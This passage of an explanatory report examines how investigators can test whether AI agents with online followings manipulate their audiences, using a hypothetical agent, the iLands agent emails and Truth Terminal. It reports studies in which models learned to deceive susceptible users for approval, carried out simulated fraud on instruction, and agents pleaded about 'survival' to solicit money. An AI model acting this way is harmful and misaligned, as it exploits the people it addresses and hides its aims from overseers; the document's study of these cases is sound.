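Before-and-after comparisons need a control too. All six themes in Li's study declined after Moltbook's shutdown. Even "my human", the phrase from the platform's instructions, fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, a steeper drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism. Li treats the decline of several themes as evidence that they had depended on people, but we can't infer a theme's source from a decline that happens whatever the source.

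### Replaying the agent without its crowd

The operator can also test whether the followers influenced the agent by removing their messages from its context. Suppose Marrow's logs contain the full text that the model received before it praised the turnip coin. The operator runs the same model on that text 100 times, and 60 of the drafts praise the coin. The operator then removes all the followers' messages and any stored memories of them, and afterward replaces them with messages about an unrelated topic, such as soup.

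If the number of drafts that praise the coin falls from 60 to 5 when the messages are removed, and to 4 when they are about soup, Marrow was mostly responding to the messages. If it falls only to 55 and 52, something else is prompting most of the praise. Repeating the test with a neutral character file can help identify the cause. A drop to 3 would point to the operator's instructions, while a result near 50 would suggest a habit the model learned in training.

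This test requires complete logs and the exact version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn. It also doesn't account for the operator's selection of drafts, since the published draft may have been the only one of its kind. And it cannot show whether anybody would have acted on what the agent wrote.

### A randomised test

The best way to measure an agent's effect on its followers is to switch the behaviour on and off at random. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that psychologists and biostatisticians regularly use it to study an intervention on a single unit. A community with only one agent is such a case.

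Marrow's operator could toss a coin every Monday to decide whether Marrow may mention the petition that week, then compare the number of signatures in the two kinds of week. Price rises, news stories and other people's campaigns are as likely to fall in one kind as the other, so over enough weeks they should roughly balance out. The operator should decide beforehand how long to run the test, to avoid stopping as soon as the result looks good.

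The main difficulty is that old posts continue to circulate. If Marrow promotes the petition one week and goes quiet the next, some signatures in the quiet week will still be due to the earlier posts, so the difference between the weeks will understate the effect. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that this leftover effect fades exponentially and recommends discarding the data from a short period after every switch. If the leftover effect falls to 37% after one day, it will be down to 14% after two and 5% after three, so discarding the first three days removes most of the problem. Without that step, the error shrinks at best with the cube root of the experiment's length, so running the experiment eight times as long would at best halve the error.

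Longer periods give old effects more time to fade, but they mean fewer coin tosses and therefore less precision. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off as a central consideration in designing such experiments. Weekly tosses for half a year give only 26 tosses, so the test will miss small effects.

A lottery for replies would work better for cultivation, because the operator can randomise over people instead of weeks. Say 400 newcomers write to Marrow, and the program answers a random half of them. Of the 200 who get an answer, 60 (30%) write again the following week, compared with 40 (20%) of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, so replies probably bring people back, but it isn't clear by how much. The two groups can also talk to each other, which may blur the difference.

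An operator who ran these tests should use something harmless, like a petition, rather than a crypto token that could lose people money. Outsiders would have to trust that the operator followed the coin tosses, unless the program published each toss in advance. Even a clear result would show only that the posts had an effect, not whether anyone intended it.

### Signs of an aim

Carroll and colleagues organise the question of manipulation around four things: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

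An **incentive** exists if influencing people increases a system's reward during training. This definition fits a model trained on its audience's reactions, but not an ordinary model merely connected to X. Marrow's model gains nothing when the turnip coin's price rises, but its operator might gain a great deal, so an investigator also needs to look at the operator's incentives. Finding an incentive doesn't prove that anybody acted on it.

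**Intent** means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues want this definition to separate a systematic pattern from something that happened by chance. They say it implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. They also admit that there is no agreed way to measure intent.

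**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask followers whether they noticed, but the question may prompt them to say yes, and they may be wrong about how the system works.

**Harm** is the hardest to settle because people disagree about which changes are bad. Someone who thinks the school garden is a waste of money will judge 400 signatures differently than its supporters do.

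Covert steering, as defined earlier, doesn't require harm, but it does require covertness, so it misses some behaviour that most people would call manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips don't need to be hidden to work. On a platform like Spore.fun, where an agent "dies" if its token falls too far, the agent could openly tell holders that selling would kill it.

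Of the four, only intent is something an agent's drafts and logs can give some evidence about. The first thing to check is consistency. If 80 of 100 drafts, across many different conversations, urge people to sign the petition, that is unlikely to be an accident, but it may well be one if only two do.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a more precise test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. If an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome, it should lose its reason to act once that outcome is guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. In one demonstration, the researchers told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", it agreed that this was a good choice, but when the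 user said "apple", it kept hinting. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) built on this definition of intention to test whether models show consistent intentions.

Marrow's operator could add a sentence to its context saying that the petition has already succeeded. If the number of drafts urging people to sign then falls from 80 in 100 to 10 in 100, Marrow was probably trying to get signatures. If it stays near 80, Marrow may just be repeating a theme.

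The added sentence can have other effects. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Mentioning C-4 by name probably made the danger obvious, although a literal reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Marrow's operator should therefore also try a sentence that mentions the petition without saying it has succeeded, such as one saying that its web page has a new photo. The banana example also shows that the test will detect an aim even if a person put it there.

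Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator may have a record of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers dispute whether such text reflects how a model reaches its answer. In some of the experiments it reviews, models changed their answers because of a hint and often did not mention it. So a record that contains no plan doesn't show that the agent had none. A note such as "thank them first, then mention the coin" would be striking, but it may be part of the character the agent is playing.

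Investigators can also check whether the agent tells different people different things. Marrow might tell coin holders to spread the word, newcomers that it is all harmless fun, and journalists that it has no interest in coins. Such differences can look suspicious even when they arise only because these groups ask different questions and the model adapts to what it reads. A fair test would send the same question many times from accounts with different profiles. Running this test afterwards is difficult. Carroll and colleagues cite a warning by Willis that organisations which personalise their messages may produce too many versions to monitor or recover.

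### Objections to attributing intent

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are sceptical of many claims that AI systems scheme. They compare these claims with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

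This mistake is especially easy to make with community agents, because thousands of followers act as their trainers. Followers can ask Marrow every day whether it secretly wants to be rich and share only the answers that sound sinister. A viral screenshot has the same weakness as "water bird" unless someone also counts the dull answers and checks what the followers asked. Summerfield and colleagues also give an example from AI research. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 became famous for a story in which the model deceived a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

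Another objection is that models play roles, and how a model behaves in a role tells us little about what it would do outside it. If Marrow's character file describes a power-hungry vegetable, its threats to take over the world are what the operator asked for. Summerfield and colleagues therefore want researchers to rule out ordinary instruction-following before they talk about scheming. They also suggest repeating the experiment with a harmless story, because a model that wavers about shutting down when its instructions conflict may waver in the same way about which dessert to recommend.

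These objections are good reasons to distrust anecdotes. They don't show that models never pursue aims, and Summerfield and colleagues say they don't claim this. The objections also help Marrow's followers little, because a role-playing agent can still persuade people to buy a coin, and the buyers lose just as much money.

It may be possible to judge such a case without deciding what the model intended. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention based on what the designers or users wanted, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. If Marrow's operator holds a large amount of the turnip coin and knows that followers buy whatever Marrow praises, it makes little difference whether the model had a plan.

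### Turning the evidence into odds

Few of these tests settle the matter on their own, but Bayes' rule shows how much each should change our minds. Suppose that one in ten agents like Marrow steers its followers. Before we look at the evidence, the odds that Marrow does are 1 to 9. We then find something that is twice as likely if an agent steers as if it does not. We multiply the odds by two:

1 to 9 × 2 = 2 to 9

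That is a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 9), or 18%. The evidence has nearly doubled the probability, but Marrow is still much more likely not to be steering anyone.

Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring the odds to 8:9, or 47%. If Marrow mentioned the coin first and its posts also Granger-cause its followers' posts, those two findings may count as only one piece of evidence, because one fast price feed could explain both. A good randomised test would give much stronger evidence. A result 20 times as likely under steering as without it would, by itself, raise the odds from 1:9 to 20:9, or 69%.

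The starting odds are a guess, and fame makes them harder to guess well. Imagine 1,000 agents that each praise a coin, of which 100 steer their followers and 900 do not. The coin then rises tenfold for 2% of the agents that steer and, by luck, for 1% of the rest. Eleven agents therefore have a spectacular success, but only two of them steered their followers. Newspapers write only about these eleven. Each seems to have moved a market, and someone who studies only them cannot find out how often the same thing happens by luck.

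The odds among these eleven are again 2 to 9. These odds already include the tenfold rise, so treating the rise as new evidence would count it twice.

Published research can have the same bias. Chaffer and colleagues chose interactions between crypto agents and their audiences that showed engagement and clear contributions to cultural discourse, and they acknowledge that this selection could have biased their study. Their examples show that some agents attract attention, but not how often this happens. A better sample would start with every agent launched on a platform in a given month, including those nobody followed.

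## Third check: what could make an agent work on its audience?

Even if the coin tosses show that Marrow's posts bring in signatures, they don't show why Marrow writes such posts. Its operator may have told it to win people over, or may keep whatever gets attention and drop the rest. The model's developer may have trained it on people's approval, or the model may be imitating the many people in its training data who wanted followers. Only the operator's instruction requires anyone to have planned the result. The cause matters to anyone who wants to stop the behaviour, because deleting a line from the character file won't remove a habit that came from training.

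### An instruction to raise money

Instructions are the most ordinary cause. The developers of Luna, a crypto agent, gave it a follower target, and the organisers of AI Village asked a group of agents to raise money for charity. The effect of such an instruction depends partly on how persuasive the model is, which researchers can measure.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion with real donations. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or a chatbot that did not try to persuade them. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The researchers told Claude to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Afterwards, each participant could give any part of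 a £1 bonus to the charity.

The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Press reports of the June 2026 version said nearly three times. The ratio is less certain than the gap of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the model.

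The same researchers' experiments on political opinions suggest that the advantage comes from making more claims. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while champion debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the model did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If this carries over to community agents, Marrow would lose most of its advantage when it posts one-line jokes on X, but keep it when it writes long replies to one follower in a private chat.

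In *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), Ren, Zheng and colleagues gave models a criminal goal instead. They simulated a social network of 110 agents. A hundred played ordinary users, each with an age and a personality, and the other ten shared an instruction to trick as many users as possible into transferring money. The fraudsters started with ready-made scam posts. They could then build trust in private messages, ask for payment, and consult each other in secret.

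When the fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, 41 of the 100 users lost money, compared with 17 when they ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude succeeded in a slightly larger share of its private chats (64% against 60%). Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the DeepSeek agents promoting the scams in public and using their accomplices to make them more visible. DeepSeek-R1's success rate in private chats also rose with the length of the conversation, from 10.8% with five rounds of messages to 60.2% with forty, which would not be unusual for a follower who chats with a bot every day.

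All the victims in this simulation were copies of one language model, which may be more or less gullible than people, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many humans would pay. Almost all the models carried out the fraud when told to, and that finding doesn't depend on who the victims were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ren and colleagues call the most conservative, refused 0.3% of the time, and only the largest Llama model often did nothing. An operator who wants an agent to defraud its followers may only need to instruct it to. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the refusal rates may be different now.

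### Training on approval

A model can also learn to manipulate people without being instructed to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An investigator who sent such a model test questions from an ordinary-looking account would probably see no manipulation.

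A milder case soon occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the signal that had limited flattery.

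*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies what happens when models compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini and each given a different life story, read both versions, wrote down what they thought, and chose one.

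The researchers trained each model in two ways. With rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model only on the version that the majority preferred. With text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. They then tested each trained model against the original in a competition on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

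| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained self | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The training rewarded models for being chosen, not for deceiving. Deception still rose as well in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The sharpest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where about one in 60 contained disinformation before training and about one in 21 did afterwards.

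The table shows that greater popularity doesn't always come with more deception. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive, while Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better. The study's summary also makes the link look clearer than it is by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning and the rise from the Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation) come from one model trained with one method.

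The audience was simulated too. El and Zou checked one case with humans, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on people. The test didn't show whether the pitches people preferred were the misleading ones.

An investigator needs to find out whether anyone trains the agent's model on its audience's reactions. Even if Marrow's operator only rents a standard model, that model may have learned from the approval of its developer's other users. If the operator also retrains it every month on Marrow's most popular posts, the operator is doing roughly what *Moloch's Bargain* describes.

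### Keeping what gets attention

An operator can produce much the same drift without training anything. Suppose 5% of Marrow's posts flatter its followers, and a flattering post is three times as likely as any other to be among the week's most liked. Every Sunday the operator replaces the examples in the character file with that week's most-liked posts, and the model reproduces the mix it finds there. The odds that a post is flattering start at 1 to 19, and each Sunday multiplies them by three:

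1:19 → 3:19 → 9:19 → 27:19

After three weeks, 59% of Marrow's posts are flattery (27 ÷ (27 + 19)). The operator may never have noticed, and may honestly say they were picking the funniest posts. A real model would copy its examples less faithfully, so the change would be slower, but dated copies of the character file would still show the change.

Selection among many agents can have the same effect. If operators shut down the agents that nobody follows, the remaining ones will tend to be good at attracting followers, even if no single agent ever changed. Spore.fun builds this kind of selection into its rules with a valuation floor.

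In 2025 some people argued that chatbot characters were spreading by getting users to copy them. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, collected cases in which users, mostly of GPT-4o, became devoted to a character that seemed to have emerged in their conversations. The characters shared themes such as spirals and AI rights. Users posted manifestos for them and "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same character in someone else's chatbot.

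*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Justis Mills, 2025) had already argued for a simpler explanation, that a chatbot that seems to wake up is going along with a story its user wants to hear. On this view, the character is a role the chatbot plays, and the interest and the posting come from the user. Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes also applies. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users in 2025, and the people who wrote about their character online were the ones it had impressed, so we can't tell from their posts how often a character tries to get itself copied.

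The characters may have resembled each other because they spread from user to user, or because all these users were talking to the same few models. One model given similar hints by a thousand people would produce similar characters even if those people had no contact with each other. If the spirals turn up just as often in the chats of people who have never seen a seed, copying isn't needed to explain the resemblance. It would also help to paste seeds and ordinary prompts of the same length into fresh conversations and count how many of the resulting characters ask the user to pass them on.

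Neither explanation requires the character to want anything. A prompt that ends with "share this" will end up in more places than one that doesn't, as with chain letters.

### Imitating people who want something

Language models are trained on text by many people trying to sell, recruit and get noticed. If an agent's character file only describes a vegetable with a popular X account, the agent may still thank people for following and ask them to share, because popular accounts do that.

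Imitation may also affect whom an agent approaches. In September 2026, Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* published two emails from senders that described themselves as AI agents. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, supposed that they had learned from training data to write to him with random security problems, as many humans do. The first sender, signing itself Tenner, said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 without pretending to be human or to be its operator. If the story is true, a person set that goal, yet the email asked for nothing and offered a list of the obstacles Tenner had met online. A reader wondered whether a human was posing as an agent, and Schneier answered "Possibly".

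Marrow's operator can run the model with a neutral character file, as in the replay test, to check whether asking for followers is a habit of the model. Finding out whether the habit came from human writing or from later training on approval is harder, and requires a copy of the model from before that training. Developers publish such copies for some open models, but rarely for the most capable ones.

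### The agents that asked strangers for $20

Several of these causes may have applied in the summer of 2026, when journalists and academics began to get emails from AI agents asking for money. Truth Terminal had asked for money long before, but these emails came from dozens of agents on iLands, a platform that the startup PawLogic launched in late July. Users there create an agent without programming and give it a name, a personality and a purpose.

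According to PawLogic's announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), everything an agent does uses up "tokens", which are credits that pay for running the AI, not units on a blockchain. An agent that runs out becomes dormant but keeps its records and assets. It can earn more credits by working for people or other agents.

*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen such emails sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform. It called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me", because each action drained its budget. Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Ernie Smith, a journalist at the newsletter Tedium, got over a dozen in three days, most offering to do his research for about $25. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes his annoyance,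 since he is a freelancer who earns his living from research.

Other agents wanted fees for stranger services, such as describing surveillance footage or explaining what an AI agent is (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all first mentioned his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, got one suggesting that it was an open question in his field whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work. Tangermann reports that Berg called it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI.

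According to Tangermann's headline, the agents say they will be shut down if they don't get the money. The words he quotes from Yun are vaguer, and the company says an unpaid agent goes to sleep, which is much less serious than "survival" suggests.

**Who set the goal?** Kaixin Tang, who founded the company, apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". He told Berg that no human had chosen the recipient or the framing. That is the company's account of its own records, but the number of emails gives no reason to doubt it. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that iLands displayed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September and that Sebo received over 50 of the emails in one week. Even if each came from a different agent, only about one agent in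 1,600 wrote to him. Agents that need money, run on a few similar models and look for people who care about AI welfare will keep finding the same few people without anyone directing them.

Tang's denial covers whom the agents wrote to and how they worded their messages, but not why they sought money. PawLogic decided that every action would cost credits and that agents could earn them. Because it designed the economy, it is responsible for what is scarce there, even though the announcement calls scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script". The users who created the agents may also have added instructions. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened with Yun, because they would need to see its instructions and the text the model received before it wrote.

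PawLogic could measure the effect of scarcity by giving ample credits to a random half of 2,000 agents. If 300 of the 1,000 agents short of credits then ask strangers for money in a week and only 40 of the others do, the shortage is causing most of the requests. If the numbers are about equal, the cause is the users' instructions or the models' tendencies.

Nobody seems to have published a total for how much the agents raised. Yun had received no orders in 26 days, and Koebler notes that agents were offering journalists stories about how little agents earn. Tang says users buy about 80% of the agents' credits, according to Inc. Russia's retelling of a *Nature* article. That figure doesn't show how much of the rest, if any, came from strangers who answered an email. Lijin Chen, a co-founder, knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher.

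The platform added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed. Tang also said the company was still reviewing limits on how many emails agents send and ways to stop several agents writing to the same person. Chen conceded that iLands can't guarantee that it will stop malicious behaviour, especially when users try to provoke it.

The agents used the emails to try to steer readers, mostly without success as far as anyone knows. They were fairly open about it, identifying themselves as AI and saying what they wanted, but the picture of a child and the talk of survival still put pressure on readers.

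The platform's plans may matter more than these first emails. PawLogic reports that agents already save successful methods as reusable skills. If an email about survival brings in $20 and a plain offer brings in nothing, the agent's saved skills will favor writing about survival again. The company also intends to train the underlying models on what happens to the agents, including whether anyone paid. That would repeat El and Zou's experiment, but with real people and their money as the reward.

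### From an experiment to a live agent

A persuasive model is of little use to an agent that can't get a reply, which may explain why the results of the donation study and the iLands emails seem so different. In the donation study, a model was far better than professionals at raising money, but Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, matched each with a conversation partner and handed them the money they could give away. In the iLands case, thousands of agents running on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek apparently struggled to earn $20, and Sebo decided not to answer the emails at all.

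Community agents are somewhere in between. Their followers have chosen to listen, unlike strangers with full inboxes, and can hear from the agent every day. But followers spend their own money. The donation study couldn't measure an effect above £1 per person, so we can't use it to predict whether someone would put £1,000 into a crypto token.

Proof that a model can persuade people is also weak evidence that a particular agent running on it does. Suppose again that one agent in ten steers its followers. Nearly all current models are persuasive, so suppose that 95% of the agents that steer run on a persuasive model and that 90% of the other agents do too. Learning that Marrow's model is persuasive then multiplies the odds that Marrow steers its followers by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 10% to 10.5%.

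Finding one of the causes in Marrow itself would count for much more. Say that 40% of agents that steer their audience have an instruction to promote a coin in their files, compared with 4% of other agents. Finding that instruction in Marrow's character file would multiply the odds by ten and raise the probability from 10% to 53%. Finding that Marrow lacks the ability to persuade people would matter more than finding that it has it. Suppose Marrow ran on one of the weaker models from the fraud simulation, which almost never got anyone to pay in a private chat. If followers still sent it thousands of pounds after chatting with it, the investigator should look harder at the operator or at the followers themselves.

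## Truth Terminal: who moved whom

When people say that an AI built a following and moved a market, they usually mean Truth Terminal. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, connected a language model to an X account in June 2024. A billionaire sent it $50,000 in July. In October it endorsed a new memecoin, and a month later the coin was worth more than $1 billion. Many of the posts have exact times and journalists followed the story closely, so we can run at least parts of all three checks. But most of what we know about how the account worked comes from Ayrey, who held some of the coin.

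### A joke religion with a human editor

In March 2024 Ayrey opened Infinite Backrooms, a website where two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other endlessly. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, in his script he told the models to explore their dreams, assured them that they were safe, and gave them a "safeword". The newsletter Pirate Wires adds that he had exposed one copy to a lot of talk about self-awareness and consciousness. The other acted as a computer, following a prompt that enthusiasts used to stop models from behaving like assistants.

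In one of about 9,000 conversations, the two copies invented a religion about Goatse, an obscene picture that pranksters had been tricking people into viewing since 1999. Walker writes in the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that Ayrey's goading helped produce the religion's main text. Ayrey picked the conversations he found interesting. On 20 April he published a mock-scholarly paper about the religion, with Claude as co-author, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

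A person had therefore prompted, selected and written up the joke two months before Truth Terminal's first post. Ayrey had put the joke in Truth Terminal's training data. The viral version of the story leaves out this human involvement. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, quotes a popular X thread in which two AIs create a meme and another AI discovers it and becomes obsessed.

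Ayrey made Truth Terminal by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. Accounts differ on what he trained it on. The LessWrong reconstruction lists about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and the paper. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, mentions Ayrey's own chats with Claude, and Walker says Ayrey used them as a diary, covering memes, past relationships and psychedelic trips. Pirate Wires attributes the model's behavior to a coding mistake. Ayrey wanted a copy of himself that would keep talking to Claude, but his code gave too much weight to his most provocative messages, the ones Claude had refused to go along with.

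Ayrey thinks this training only opened up something already present in Llama, since the bot's range goes well beyond anything he discussed with Claude. That may be true of its humour. An easy way to check whether it is true of Goatse would be to give the original Llama the same feed and count how often it brings up the subject.

Truth Terminal's first post, on 17 June, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". It didn't mention Goatse for over two weeks. Then, according to the LessWrong reconstruction, a user asked a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts" at 12:06 am on 8 July, and about three hours later the bot replied with its first reference to Goatse. The subject came from Ayrey's choice of training data, though the user may have affected the date. A model trained on that much Goatse material was going to bring it up eventually, and a question about crude jokes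 was a natural occasion. This explanation is simpler than the reconstruction's comparison to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on.

### How a draft became a post

The model used a program that Ayrey calls World Interface, which showed it part of its X feed and let it type commands, including one to post. The on-screen instructions were to always return to Twitter, and they described the posting command as the model's best friend. Walker observes that X seems to be the bot's favourite application by far, but given these instructions, frequent posting is no evidence that the model wanted an audience.

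Typing the command did not publish anything. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and Ayrey could look at several of these continuations, or branches, before going further. He told CIP that he selects branches and navigates "down into branches of novelty". This gives an operator more influence than choosing one of several drafts, because each choice becomes part of the text the model continues. If an operator chooses among four branches at each of five steps, the public sees the end of one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible conversations.

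Ayrey has described his own part in several ways. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes him as writing in mid-July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts the bot replied to. In October 2024, in The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey insisted that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he did not inject messages into its prompts. A year later he told Walker that it could not post without him. If it was about to publish something truly horrible, such as a call to riot, he would ask for more responses. Otherwise, he said, he couldn't "cheat" and had to let it tweet, and he tried to choose the answer that best represented the AI's intent.

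These statements are mostly compatible, because Ayrey could leave every word to the model and still decide what the public read. But when the branches conflicted, Ayrey decided which one represented the model's intent. His admissions are easier to believe than his denials, because the coin's buyers were paying for the idea of an independent AI and he had little to gain by undermining it.

On the first check, it is fairly clear that a human chose what the agent published, at least for ordinary posts. He told Pirate Wires that there are things he doesn't let Truth Terminal tweet. We do not know how much his choices changed the output. If nine branches in ten were roughly the same as what he posted, they made little difference, but if only one in fifty was, he was closer to being the author. We could find out only from his logs, and only if they included the branches he rejected.

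### The $50,000 grant

On 8 July 2024 Ayrey posted a picture of what Truth Terminal had told him it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared it with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". He was already one of the account's first few dozen followers, according to Pirate Wires. The bot soon posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy and release it.

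Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. The bot replied with a list: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for adjusting the model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, worth roughly $50,000.

Ayrey first raised the subject of money publicly, in his picture, and Andreessen then approached the account himself and suggested the grant. That is enough to explain why the bot turned to Andreessen when so many others were courting it, though Blockworks guesses that Ayrey nudged it. The list may have affected the size of the grant, since its priced items come to between $30,000 and $45,000, which leaves a little of the grant for the processor and the stipend.

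The request also shows how limited the agent was. When Andreessen asked where to send the money, the model made up a bitcoin address, according to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*. Ayrey created a real wallet and put its address into the post. This was sensible, because money sent to the made-up address would have been lost for good, but it means he changed the model's words in this case as well as choosing them.

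Truth Terminal may have asked for money only because it was asked what it needed. A model role-playing a trapped AI will probably list some needs when a billionaire asks about them. To test whether the bot had any particular aim, Ayrey could give the same exchange to the original Llama 100 times. If 90 of the answers also asked for hardware and a bit of security, the request would be little evidence of an aim specific to Truth Terminal. He could also tell Truth Terminal that its funding was already secure and see whether it still asked for money.

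Whether anything was covert depends on a private conversation between Ayrey and Andreessen. Ayrey says that Andreessen contacted him to check that the bot was truly autonomous and paid once he was satisfied. Andreessen, who called the money a "no-strings attached grant" on his podcast, did not respond to the BBC's request for comment. If Andreessen did ask, he cared about who was writing, so it matters whether Ayrey told him about the branches. Without evidence that Ayrey misled him, the episode looks like an open request to a willing donor, which steered him only as any successful grant application would.

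### A coin for people who paid attention

During the same exchange, the bot also pitched Andreessen a token that people could buy only if they had "a certain level of engagement with me on the site". Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that users then began "farming" the bot, interacting with it in the hope of qualifying. The farming gradually slowed until GOAT appeared in October.

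The token proposal is the closest Truth Terminal came to cultivating a following. If the token had appeared, it would have rewarded people for paying attention to the bot. Crypto projects often favour their most active users, so a model trained on internet text could easily suggest the same.

Truth Terminal brought up the idea again in a Backrooms conversation that Ettinger quotes, from when the account had 8,500 followers. It listed a token launch to raise $5 million as one of its goals. The LessWrong reconstruction found only one public hint of the idea in the three months before GOAT, a post about plans for a coin called $TRUTH. An agent trying to keep people engaged by promising a reward would probably have mentioned the reward more often, though Ayrey may have passed over drafts that did.

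The proposal's effect on followers' behaviour is also hard to measure. The grant was attracting attention at the same time, so a jump in replies could have come from people who had just heard that a billionaire was paying a chatbot. An investigator could separate the two effects by counting replies per person. A thousand replies from 1,000 newcomers would probably reflect curiosity about the grant, while the same number from 50 newcomers would look much more like farming. Old replies on X would provide enough data for this, though any that people have since deleted would be missing.

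If the farming was as widespread as Squiffs suggests, the proposal probably brought people back for a reason the bot had stated openly. Ayrey shares responsibility because he let the post through.

### Who started GOAT?

The reconstruction gives clock times for the night of 10 October 2024:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 pm | Truth Terminal posts about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus | – |
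| 11:17 pm | An X user shows it a new coin with that name, GOAT | 66 |
| 1:16 am | Ayrey asks whether it endorses the coin and would buy some | 119 |
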